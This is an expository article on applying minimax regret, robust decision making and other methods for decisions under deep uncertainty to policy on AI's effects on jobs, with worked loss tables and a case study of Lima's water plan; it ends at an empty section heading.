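# No-Regret and Adaptive Policy for the Uncertain Effects of AI on Jobs

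## What is uncertain about AI and jobs

No-regret and adaptive policies are meant for decisions whose results depend on a future that nobody can forecast with confidence. A no-regret policy leaves society at least as well off as it would be without the policy, in every future that planners consider. An adaptive policy includes a plan for changing it as evidence arrives. Planners first used both for problems such as flood control and climate change, and researchers now apply them to the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on employment.

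Governments face serious risks whether they respond to AI's effects on jobs now or wait. If a government expands benefits, funds retraining or builds a new payment system now and AI then changes little, it will have spent the money and may be stuck with a program that does no good. If it waits for clear evidence, help may reach people long after they needed it, because laws, staff and computer systems take time to put in place. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their effects arrives slowly.

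### Displacement and the unemployment rate

Displacement is the loss of jobs or hours because AI does work that employers used to pay people to do. It can happen without a layoff, for example when a firm stops hiring junior staff or cuts shifts. It differs from unemployment because a displaced worker may find another job within weeks.

The US unemployment rate comes from a monthly survey of households. Apart from people on temporary layoff, the survey counts someone as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and have looked for work in the past four weeks. The rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labor force, which is everyone who is employed or unemployed. People who stop looking are no longer counted in either number.

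The unemployment rate can understate job losses from AI because it leaves out people who stop looking for work. In a country of 1,000 adults, with 600 employed and 25 looking for work, the unemployment rate is 25/625, or 4 percent. If AI eliminates 50 of those jobs and all 50 workers look for new ones, the rate triples to 12 percent. If 30 of them give up looking, it rises to 7.6 percent, and if all 50 give up, it rises only to 4.3 percent. The labor force participation rate, which is the labor force as a share of the adult population, does fall when people give up looking. Neither rate changes when a worker moves to a job at half the pay.

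Unemployment insurance (UI) pays public benefits for a limited time to people who have lost a job. U.S. states run it under federal rules, and in most states regular benefits last at most 26 weeks.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

*Radical Uncertainty and Artificial Intelligence* (Bun, 2023) draws on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, people know the probabilities of the outcomes or can estimate them. A fire insurer, for example, cannot tell which house will burn but knows roughly how many will. Under uncertainty, nobody can estimate the probabilities with any accuracy. Deep uncertainty is a wider term for situations where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes.

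The question of how AI will affect jobs meets all of these conditions. Economists use different models of how automation affects wages. People who care most about total output will rank possible futures differently from people who care most about steady work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about probabilities. The answers also depend partly on how the question is worded. In a large survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labor was 2116. Those dates were 13 and 48 years earlier than in the previous round of the survey. More data of the usual kind will not quickly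 turn this into a problem of risk, in which the probabilities are known.

### From a rounding error to a wage collapse

The best-known low estimate belongs to Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT. Acemoglu asked how much AI would add over ten years to total factor productivity (TFP), meaning the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lays out the four inputs:

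$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 \approx 0.0066$$

AI can affect tasks that produce a fifth of GDP, and 23 percent of those tasks would be profitable to automate. The average cost saving is 27 percent, and labor accounts for 53.5 percent of the value added. Multiplying these four figures gives a gain of 0.66 percent over a decade.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with different inputs, multiplying 60, 50, 40 and 57 percent, and got 6.8 percent, ten times his figure. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reaches about 20 percent by projecting the gains from better models forward and applying them to every task AI can affect, without a separate discount for tasks that would be unprofitable to automate. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that Acemoglu's figure is low partly because he judges that measured cost savings come mostly from easy tasks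 and that harder ones will go more slowly.

A small gain in productivity can accompany a noticeable loss in employment, but Acemoglu expects the effect on jobs to be small too. A July 2026 essay, available in Chinese in Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), estimates that AI could fully replace less than 5 percent of work in ten years. Multiplying the first two inputs above gives a similar figure of 4.6 percent.

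Korinek and Suh (2024) are at the other end with *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They define AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task humans can. They break all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do each one. In their model, machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computation, and that amount rises over time.

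Automation then pulls wages in two directions. It makes the economy richer, which raises the value of the tasks only people can do, and it crowds workers into fewer of those tasks. Investment helps workers, because more machines make human labor relatively scarce. If Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the stock of capital and *L* the amount of labor, labor keeps its scarcity value only while

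$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi}$$

Korinek and Suh start their simulations with *K*/*L* at 4.6 and Φ at 0.608, so the right-hand side is about 1.6 and the condition for labor to be scarce holds by a wide margin. If capital did not grow, the condition would fail once machines could do 82 percent of tasks. Past that point, an extra worker would be worth no more than an extra unit of capital. With their starting values, the wage would then be almost two-thirds below its initial level, even though some tasks would still need people.

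The path of wages and output depends on how complex human work can get. If there are always enough harder tasks left to automate, wages can rise forever, and in the business-as-usual simulation output grows about 2 percent a year with wages roughly keeping pace. If the complexity of human tasks has a limit and machines reach it in 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete, while output growth settles at 18 percent a year. If machines reach the limit in five years, wages collapse after about three.

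Nobody has measured the shape of that tail, which is the key input. Wages also depend on more than the technology, since Korinek and Suh show that they can keep growing if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests. Their model has no unemployment because everybody works at whatever wage the market offers, so a collapse in the demand for labor would appear entirely as lower pay.

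### A temporary shock or a lasting fall

Korinek and Suh's remaining simulation should worry designers of benefit programs the most. In it, AI quickly automates a large batch of tasks, perhaps most office work, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse much as they do in the five-year case, then start to rise around year 9, once investment catches up and labor becomes scarce again.

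In a temporary shock, the demand for labor recovers once capital, firms and workers have adjusted, though this can take most of a decade, many times longer than unemployment insurance lasts. In a lasting fall, no amount of adjustment brings the demand back. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) argues that labor was the scarce input in the industrial age, when average pay rose about twentyfold, but that there is no reason for it to stay scarce if machines can do everything workers do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, leans toward expecting a lasting fall. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 he argued that enduring job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

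Temporary and lasting falls in wages call for different help. Someone caught in a temporary shock needs income and perhaps training until work returns. After a lasting fall, there may be no comparable work to return to, and people would need income other than wages. But the simulated paths look alike in their first years, so a government could not tell from falling wages alone whether the fall was temporary or lasting.

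An overall recovery can also hide permanent losses for the people first hit. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points to telephone operators in the 1930s and to manufacturing workers who lost their jobs to Chinese competition. Many struggled to find new jobs.

### Three camps and what divides them

Tawil's April 2026 paper sorts the debate into three camps, the alarmed, the patient and the excited.

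People alarmed about AI's effect on jobs expect it to be able to do the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions within a decade. They think employers will then prefer AI, because it costs less and works around the clock, and will lay off large numbers of people. They also think new jobs will not make up for the losses, since AI is advancing across many fields at once and may take over the new tasks as well. The argument depends on every step. Its supporters can point to GDPval, an OpenAI test built from real professional tasks averaging seven hours each, on which expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a professional's 83 percent of the time. They also cite a Stanford finding that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16 percent in relative terms after ChatGPT appeared, though other researchers dispute how much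 of that decline AI caused.

The patient camp, which includes Acemoglu, expects change over several decades. Its slogan, "AI as normal technology", comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In their view, AI systems still fail at many long and complex tasks, partly because they do not learn on the job as people do. The systems are also unreliable. If one is right 99 percent of the time and nobody knows which 1 percent is wrong, somebody may still have to check everything. Firms also reorganize slowly, as when factories took more than forty years to make full use of electricity.

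People excited about AI focus on the jobs they think it will create. They expect work to shift toward tasks AI cannot do and new kinds of business to appear. They also expect cheaper goods and services to leave people with money to spend elsewhere, much of it on things they want from other people. Tawil cites a study of Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 and increased employment by 23 percent, mostly by making new products. A firm can grow at the expense of competitors, so this is weaker evidence about total employment. The investor Marc Andreessen is confident that markets will deliver such results unaided. The economist David Autor makes the much weaker claim that they are possible if institutions steer AI that way.

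The alarmed disagree with the patient about how fast AI's abilities will improve and how fast employers will adopt it. They disagree with the excited about whether enough new work will appear in time to offset what AI takes over.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents scenarios that each assign numbers to how much work AI does by 2030 and how many new human tasks appear for each task automated. The paper comes from Anthropic, which sells AI, though its model is fairly standard. The unemployment levels for the upper two scenarios come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

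| Scenario for 2030 | Share of all tasks done with AI | New human tasks per task automated | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 0.5 | +1.6% | 0.1 point higher than without AI |
| Substantial | 12% | 0.25 | +8.3% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | 30% | 0 | +32% | nearly 12% |

In all three scenarios, the faster AI spreads, the fewer new tasks it brings. None of them shows the future that people excited about AI expect, with rapid adoption and plenty of new work, although the model could represent it. The unemployment figures may also be too low, even if the scenarios' assumptions are right, because the model leaves out robots and the spiral in which people who lose their jobs spend less, causing others to lose theirs.

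### Evidence that has moved since April

Some of the patient camp's evidence about AI's abilities is now out of date. Tawil cited weak results on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported at the test's launch that humans could solve every environment and that leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Tawil's other main evidence was the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects that take people days. In March, the best system completed 4.17 percent of them acceptably, but newer models have since replaced the one it used.

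Tawil also cited the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had argued that AI's inability to learn on the job was a critical bottleneck. Patel said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that he had changed his mind, and he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

This weakens one of the patient camp's premises but barely affects the others. High scores on reasoning tests don't show that workplaces such as a hospital's billing department have been redesigned to use AI. Acemoglu has conceded about as much. A revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes an October 2026 interview in which he acknowledged that AI agents had arrived faster than expected but maintained that their adoption in production was still slow. The test scores and Patel's reversal also provide little evidence about whether new jobs will appear.

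### What forecasters expect

The most comprehensive survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with strong forecasting records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave moderate AI progress by 2030 a 47 percent chance and rapid progress a 14 percent chance. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. The economists' main forecasts still stayed near historical trends, largely because they expected adoption to lag.

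In the rapid case, by contrast, the median economist expected labor force participation to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 59.1 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050. The economists attributed about half of the decline, some 10 million jobs, to AI. The Congressional Budget Office projects participation of 62.2 percent in 2050. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that the same economists expected unemployment to rise only from 4 to 6 percent by 2030. Under these two medians, the share of adults with a job would fall by about 4.5 percentage points in five years. Only about one of those points would be higher unemployment, and the rest would be people outside the labor force, some of whom would have retired anyway.

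The spread around these medians is very wide. For participation in 2030 under rapid progress, HCAMag gives a range from 54.7 percent at the 10th percentile to 62.3 percent at the 90th, where participation barely changes. By the institute's conversion of 2.76 million people per point, that range spans about 21 million people, even though the forecast already assumes rapid AI progress. For 2050 the range is 45.5 to 61 percent.

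The survey also closed at the end of February 2026, so the 14 percent figure predates most of this year's advances. The economists might well give a higher number today, though their reasons for expecting slow adoption would still apply.

The public expects something in between. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and ran the median answers through their model, which produced a result close to the substantial scenario. Employment in cognitive occupations (office, sales, professional and managerial work) fell 4 percent by 2030. Respondents also disagreed widely. When asked what share of the work AI can do will actually go to it in 2030, the middle half gave answers ranging from 22 to 61 percent.

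Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. They note that AI's effects on the labor market have been muted so far, which is equally consistent with the effects staying small and with a much larger change having only just begun. In their model, almost all of the difference between the scenarios comes after 2027, so a government that waits for employment data to show which one is happening will probably wait at least until then.

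## Comparing policies without agreed probabilities

Governments have to choose a policy even when they cannot tell whether AI's effect on jobs is small or large, temporary or lasting. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices. These rules can lead to different policies even when everyone accepts the same figures, as a small example shows.

### Regret in a worked example

Suppose a government is choosing among three policies. *Wait* means doing nothing until the evidence is clear. *Prepare* means passing standby laws and modernizing benefit systems so money can reach people quickly if they need it. *Full program* means paying broad income support and funding retraining now. The shock to jobs from AI may then be mild, sharp but temporary, or lasting.

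The losses below are illustrative and in billions of dollars. Each combines wasted government spending with the harm to displaced workers that the policy fails to prevent.

| Policy | Mild shock | Sharp but temporary shock | Lasting shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 300 | 900 |
| Prepare | 20 | 120 | 500 |
| Full program | 400 | 250 | 200 |

Waiting costs nothing if AI changes little and 900 if work never comes back. The full program does worst in the mild future, where most of the money goes to people who would have managed without it. Each policy has the smallest loss in exactly one future, so we cannot choose between them from the table alone.

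Regret is the difference between how a policy does in a given future and how the best available policy would have done there. If *L*(*a*, *s*) is the loss from policy *a* in future *s*, and *A* is the menu, meaning the full list of policies under consideration, then regret is

$$R(a,s) = L(a,s) - \min_{b \in A} L(b,s)$$

In the lasting shock, the full program has the smallest loss, 200, so the regret of waiting is 900 − 200 = 700. Every other regret is likewise a policy's loss minus the smallest loss in the same scenario.

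| Policy | Mild shock | Sharp but temporary shock | Lasting shock | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 180 | 700 | 700 |
| Prepare | 20 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Full program | 400 | 130 | 0 | 400 |

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is Prepare, at 300.

Savage's contemporary Abraham Wald had proposed a more pessimistic rule, which picks the policy with the smallest worst loss. The worst losses are 900 for Wait, 500 for Prepare and 400 for the full program, so Wald's rule picks the full program. Someone who trusts a set of probabilities would instead pick the policy with the lowest expected loss, found by multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results. If the probabilities are 97 percent for the mild shock, 2 percent for the temporary one and 1 percent for the lasting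 one, Wait is the best choice, with an expected loss of 15, compared with 26.8 for Prepare and 395 for the full program.

Minimax regret and Wald's rule differ here in how they treat losses that no policy could have avoided. A lasting shock causes a loss of at least 200 whatever the government does. Wald's rule counts that 200 against Prepare, but minimax regret excludes it because regret is only the part of a loss that a better decision would have prevented.

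A government also need not apply one policy to everybody. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that when a planner has two options, does not know which is better, and may mix them, minimax regret always mixes. Let *Mₐ* be the most that option *a* can save compared with option *b* in any future, and *M_b* the most that *b* can save compared with *a*. The largest regret under the best mix is

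$$\frac{M_a M_b}{M_a + M_b}$$

Suppose the government can use only Wait and the full program. Wait saves at most 400, in the mild shock, and the full program saves at most 700, in the lasting one. The formula gives about 255, well below the 400 that the government would risk by choosing the full program for everyone. The government achieves this by covering 64 percent of workers. Covering more would waste more in the mild future, and covering fewer would leave more harm in the lasting one.

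With all three policies available, the best mix assigns Prepare to 59 percent of workers and the full program to the other 41 percent, which reduces the largest regret from 300 to about 176. A federal country could try something like this by running the program in some states first. The arithmetic assumes that losses scale with the number of workers covered, which is doubtful for a whole economy because people spend their benefits across state lines. Workers in the other states might also object to getting less help for the same misfortune.

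### How a policy nobody picks can change the choice

The main objection to minimax regret is that its results depend on which policies are compared. For example, a fourth policy, a permanent income guarantee for every adult, could be added to the original three, with losses of 800, 700 and 50. It is extremely expensive unless the shock is lasting, in which case it works better than the other three. Adding it lowers the smallest possible loss under a lasting shock from 200 to 50, so every other policy's regret in that future rises by 150.

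| Policy | Mild shock | Sharp but temporary shock | Lasting shock | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 180 | 850 | 850 |
| Prepare | 20 | 0 | 450 | 450 |
| Full program | 400 | 130 | 150 | 400 |
| Income guarantee | 800 | 580 | 0 | 800 |

The choice moves from Prepare to the full program, even though neither policy has changed and the government does not adopt the guarantee. Adding any other policy would have the same effect if it cut the loss from a lasting shock below 100 but cost too much in other scenarios to be chosen itself.

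Theorists say that minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a third option should not reverse someone's preference between two others. Removing an option can also change preferences. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a regret minimizer who is indifferent among three actions but, when one is removed, strictly prefers one of the other two. Wald's rule and expected loss avoid this problem because each policy's score depends only on its own losses.

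Menu dependence also lets interested parties manipulate the choice. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option with the lowest cost in at least one future can become the minimax regret choice if somebody adds a suitable new option. Each of the three original policies meets that condition, so a lobbyist could get any of them selected. To bring back Wait, for example, the lobbyist could add a scheme that gains the country 700 in the mild future and loses 2,000 in each of the others. Nobody would adopt this scheme, but it would raise the regret of each original policy in the mild future by 700. Wait would then have the smallest maximum regret, at 700, compared with 720 for Prepare and 1,100 for the full program.

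Defenders of minimax regret reply that the weakness is narrower than it looks. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) sets out a weaker principle that minimax regret satisfies. Under this principle, adding options that are not strictly the best in any future cannot change which of the original options looks best. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that this rules out the decoy effect, in which a seller adds a clearly inferior product to make another look good.

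On this view, the guarantee changed the choice for a sensible reason. The guarantee is evidence that a country can get through a lasting shock at a loss of 50, which makes a loss of 500 a worse mistake than it first appeared. This is a good reply if the guarantee is feasible. It fails for the lobbyist's scheme, which is also the best option in one future but exists only on paper. Using minimax regret therefore requires checking that every policy under comparison is feasible, and reporting whether the choice changes when a doubtful one is removed.

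The econometrician Charles Manski has done much to bring minimax regret into policy analysis. In earlier work on what he calls actualist rationality, he argued that a planner needs to choose reasonably from the options that actually exist, and need not be consistent across hypothetical sets of options. This argument is convincing for a planner who receives a fixed list, but less so for legislators, who write their own lists and bargain over what goes on them.

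Defenders can also point out that anyone who wants to use regret without violating independence has to supply probabilities. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* proves that any rule based on regrets violates independence unless it amounts to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities.

### The case for using probabilities anyway

Bayesians are willing to assign probabilities to one-off events such as AI's effect on employment. They treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person revises by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. Their formal argument starts from consistency. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) recounts Anscombe and Aumann's proof that a short list of axioms, none of which refers to the menu of available options, characterizes expected utility. Anyone whose choices obey those axioms acts as if weighing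 outcomes by probabilities, even if they never write them down.

A more practical argument against minimax regret is that it ignores how likely each scenario is. In the original table, it picks Prepare whether the chance of a lasting shock is one in three or one in a million, and most people would want that difference to affect the choice.

Even without probabilities, analysts still have to judge likelihood when they decide which futures to include in the table. Leaving a future out treats it as impossible. If they add an extreme future in which the full program would save 1,000 compared with Prepare, the minimax-regret choice changes to the full program, however far-fetched that future is.

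The usual approach requires deciding whose probabilities the government should use, and that choice determines which policy has the lowest expected loss. At probabilities of 97, 2 and 1 percent, it is Wait. At 90, 7 and 3 percent, it is Prepare, with an expected loss of 41 against 48 for Wait. At 30, 10 and 60 percent, it is the full program, with 265 against 318 for Prepare. Someone who expects AI to spread over several decades could defend the first set of probabilities, and someone who expects machines to do most office work within ten years could defend the last. Sarma and colleagues found that people with the same training and data still disagree, which suggests that more discussion won't lead these two people to agree.

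Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, objects to policy analysis that hides this kind of disagreement behind precise figures, a habit he calls "incredible certitude". One form is "dueling certitudes", where researchers make contradictory predictions from different assumptions. The widely differing estimates of AI's effect on productivity come close to this when people quote them without their assumptions.

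Manski blames incentives, because scientists gain from strong and novel findings and the public rewards people who offer simple answers. He also rejects the common advice to choose the simplest theory that fits the data, because nobody has shown that this leads to better decisions. In his approach, researchers keep only the assumptions they can defend, report the range of outcomes consistent with the data, and then apply a rule such as minimax regret to that range.

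A Bayesian could average the experts' odds, but the average would depend on the choice of experts and would conceal that some of them favor opposite policies. A middle course is to keep several sets of odds and compute each policy's expected regret under each set. With the three sets above, the largest expected regret is 438 for Wait, 186 for Prepare and 391 for the full program, so Prepare does best by this measure. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* also weights each set of odds, so that implausible sets count for less.

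Probabilities remain useful even when people disagree about them. An analyst can calculate how likely an outcome must be for two policies to be equally good, then ask people whether they think it is more or less likely than that. Many disagreements about likelihood do not affect the choice, because the estimates all fall on the same side of the threshold.

### Robust decision making

All the rules so far need a short list of futures and one loss figure for each policy in each future. Real policies have many uncertain inputs and several goals. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed robust decision making for such problems at RAND, a US policy research organization.

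The method grew out of an argument about computer models of war. In 1982 a British task force spent two months sailing to the Falkland Islands after Argentina seized them. RAND staff who distrusted combat simulations challenged the modelers to use the time to predict the outcome. The modelers declined, saying their simulations were for insight, not prediction. The skeptics wondered what insight was worth if nobody could trust the predictions. Bankes later distinguished models that stand in for the real world, which researchers must validate first, from exploratory models, which they run many times to see what follows from different assumptions.

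*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents robust decision making as an alternative to planning around a best-estimate future. Conventional analysts ask people to agree on probabilities and then calculate the best policy. In robust decision making, analysts start from proposed policies and look for the circumstances in which each would fail. People who disagree about the future may still agree on a policy once they see when it would fail.

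Analysts begin by drawing up four lists with the people who will make the decision or be affected by it. Levers are the actions a government could take. Uncertainties are the factors outside its control. Models are the equations or simulations that connect actions to results. Measures are the outcomes people care about, such as public cost or lost income.

Analysts then test every policy in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain factors. These should include futures that each side in the dispute takes seriously. The results go into a database that shows how each policy did in each future.

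The next step is scenario discovery, in which an algorithm searches the database for a short description of the futures where a policy fails. Suppose a benefit program fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and 150 of those failures are among the 180 futures where AI takes over tasks quickly and few new tasks appear. This description captures 75 percent of all failures, which is its coverage, and the program fails in 83 percent of the futures that fit it, which is its density. A broader description would capture more failures but also include more futures where the program works. Analysts look for a description that has high coverage and density and is simple enough to discuss in a meeting.

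Once analysts know the conditions under which a policy fails, they revise it and test it again. They might add a measure that helps under those conditions, or turn a fixed plan into a pathway, a planned sequence of measures with conditions for moving from one to the next. Finally, they show the trade-offs between goals under the remaining policies, such as how many more futures a policy would succeed in if spending increased. The people responsible for the decision then choose among these policies.

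The goal is usually a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, even if it is best in none. Applying this test requires setting a limit on acceptable regret. If a government can accept regret of up to 300 in the original three-policy example, Prepare passes in all three futures, while Wait and the full program each pass in two. If the limit is 200, each policy passes in two futures, and the test no longer separates them.

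Analysts can also set the limit on the outcome itself, for example by requiring that displaced workers lose no more than a fifth of their income. Unlike a limit on regret, this avoids menu dependence, because adding another policy to the menu cannot change whether a program meets the limit.

Robust decision making has a version of the Bayesian problem. If analysts find that a policy succeeds in 80 percent of futures, that figure depends on how they chose the futures, so it is not the probability that the policy will succeed. Sampling evenly between a low and a high value gives the extremes as much weight as the middle, and widening the range usually produces more failures. A description of the conditions under which the policy fails is more useful than a count, because readers can judge for themselves how likely those conditions are.

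Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that this family of methods could repair the fractured conversation among experts, officials and the public. Researchers have tested some of the tools in laboratories and in the field, but there is not yet enough evidence to support a claim that broad.

### Lima's water plan

Water agencies have used robust decision making more than anyone else, and a project in Peru shows the whole process. Lima has nearly 10 million people and gets about 6 millimeters of rain a year. Its water utility, SEDAPAL, had a master plan of 12 large projects costing $2.3 billion, including reservoirs, tunnels and desalination plants, and was considering two more for $400 million. It had based the plan on a single projection of demand and on the historical climate. *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector* (Kalra, Groves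 and colleagues, 2015) tested all 14 projects against a much wider range of conditions.

The levers were the 14 projects. The measures were cost and reliability, which the utility defined as meeting at least 90 percent of demand 90 percent of the time, measured monthly. For the model, the team built SEDAPAL's first simulation of the city's rivers, reservoirs and treatment plants.

The team considered three uncertainties. Demand in 2040 could be from 730 million to 1,790 million cubic meters a year, compared with 855 million at the time. River flows could fall by 60 percent or rise by 90 percent. Three of the projects faced legal or environmental obstacles that might prevent the utility from building them. The team combined demand and river flow into 300 futures and examined each with and without those three projects.

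Lima's existing system barely passed, meeting 90.4 percent of demand 90 percent of the time. Without new investment, it would fail in 2040 if demand rose above about 920 million cubic meters, regardless of river flow. SEDAPAL projected demand of 1,125 million. Building everything would help in many futures, but the system would still fail if demand was much higher than projected or the rivers were much drier.

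The 14 projects allow more than 16,000 combinations. The team used an optimizer to find promising ones at full, three-quarter and half budgets, then simulated them. Assuming all the projects were feasible, the best portfolios compared as follows.

| Portfolio | Cost | Where it achieves reliable supply |
|---|---|---|
| Six projects | $1.24 billion | Demand near the utility's projection, with river flows as in the past |
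| Ten projects | $1.83 billion | A few more futures, with higher demand or drier rivers |
| Twelve projects | $2.48 billion | No futures beyond those the ten projects cover |

The last two projects made no difference before 2040 in any future, because other projects already met demand in the part of the city they would serve. Leaving them out saved more than $600 million, about a quarter of the cost. Even the full-budget portfolio excluded one reservoir, because in dry conditions it took water from a treatment plant that would have used it better.

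The outlook was much worse without the three difficult projects, because supply could then be reliable only if demand stayed below the utility's projection, or below today's level if the rivers ran very dry. A different set of six projects, again costing $1.24 billion, achieved nearly all of what was still possible. Spending up to the full budget made supply reliable in just one more of the 300 futures. Kalra and colleagues advised the utility to work on removing the obstacles to the difficult projects and, if it could not, to spend its money on efficiency and reducing demand.

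Two treatment works and a reservoir scheme appear in both six-project sets. The team's strategy was to start with the projects common to every portfolio, monitor demand, river flow and feasibility, and build the others only if conditions made them necessary. It called the early projects "no-regret", using the term more loosely than the strict definition, which requires a measure to do no harm in any future.

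Kalra and colleagues report that the work also helped the utility win support from regulators and budget agencies. This is their assessment of their own study, and it will be years before anyone knows whether the plan suits Lima's future climate. The savings are easier to trust because they depend on the simple finding that two projects duplicate others, and reaching it required no rainfall forecast.

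### What a study of AI and jobs would need

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full robust decision making study of AI and job loss, but the method can handle economic policy. An early RAND application compared a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax plus technology subsidies across 1,611 futures. The combination had lower regret except where climate damage was small or new technology spread easily by itself.

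*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) comes closest. Sytsma, also at RAND, simulated 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of futures and measured each package's regret and robustness. The model separates horizontal automation, in which machines take over work that people do, from vertical automation, which improves processes that machines already run. Every best-performing package included strong incentives for vertical automation, whichever goal Sytsma prioritized.

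That result is about steering technology and is of little use for deciding how to help people who lose their jobs. The packages contain no unemployment benefits or retraining, and the outcomes measured are growth in income and inequality. Sytsma defines robustness as the probability of achieving a desired outcome across scenarios, so the scores also depend on how the scenarios were drawn.

Other recent work describes possible futures but does not systematically test policies against them. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) set out four scenarios for the next 30 years. They do not assign them probabilities, which they consider "exceedingly difficult". In two scenarios, AI does not reduce the number of workers. In another, unemployment ends up 1 percentage point higher and labor force participation 1 point lower,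 with 2 percent fewer workers. In the most severe, unemployment rises by 2 points, participation falls by 4, the number of workers falls by 6 percent, and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital.

Dynan and colleagues conclude that policies robust to different scenarios would be especially valuable. But they mostly discuss which policies would suit each scenario, and testing robustness would also require examining how each policy performs in the scenarios it was not designed for. They also leave out a future in which AI has only small effects, where an expensive program would do worst.

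*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026) examines what happens to tax receipts. A full study would need this because a government may have to pay for benefits while its revenue from wage taxes shrinks. In July 2026, Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* workshop brought 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organizations to Washington. They mapped two very different futures and looked for actions that would be worth taking in 2026 under either one. A workshop like this can produce the four lists that robust decision making starts from, but not the simulations.

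Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts similarly, to build scenarios rather than as single estimates to optimize around. Existing work already provides ranges for several of the inputs. The table includes wage insurance, a temporary payment that replaces part of the lost wages when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job.

| Part of the study | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| Levers | Size and length of unemployment benefits; wage insurance; retraining; a standby payment system; taxes to fund them |
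| Uncertainties | Share of tasks done with AI in 2030 (4 to 30 percent in the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues); new human tasks per task automated (0 to 0.5 in the same scenarios); fall in the number of workers (0 to 6 percent in those of Dynan and colleagues); how long the shock lasts; how fast agencies can pay |
| Models | A labor market model with unemployment, joined to a model of federal and state budgets |
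| Measures | Income that displaced workers lose; weeks from job loss to first payment; public cost; employment several years later |

Computing power would not be an obstacle. Testing 20 policy packages in 1,000 futures would take 20,000 model runs, and most economic models run far faster than the Lima simulation, which took five minutes for each future.

Building the model is harder. Korinek and Suh's model has no unemployment, and the one behind the 2030 scenarios leaves out how job losses and falling spending reinforce each other. A useful model would need to include both unemployment and this feedback, along with estimates of how well each program works in a shrinking job market. Most evaluations of retraining come from times when employers were hiring, so a study would have to treat retraining's effectiveness as uncertain too, and test low values as well as high ones.

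People would also have to agree on the measures, or at least agree to report several. The loss table at the start of this section adds public money to workers' hardship, counting a dollar of each equally. A budget office and a trade union might accept every simulation and still disagree about that weighting. Robust decision making lets them keep the two measures separate and see how each policy trades one off against the other.

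Time may be the tightest constraint. The Lima team held its first workshop in December 2013 and presented its results in March 2015. A study of AI and jobs that began now and took as long would report in early 2028, just after the scenarios for 2030 begin to diverge. A team could finish sooner by adapting an existing model, and by publishing a rough version first and rerunning the analysis whenever the evidence about AI changed.

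## No-regret measures, low-regret measures and options

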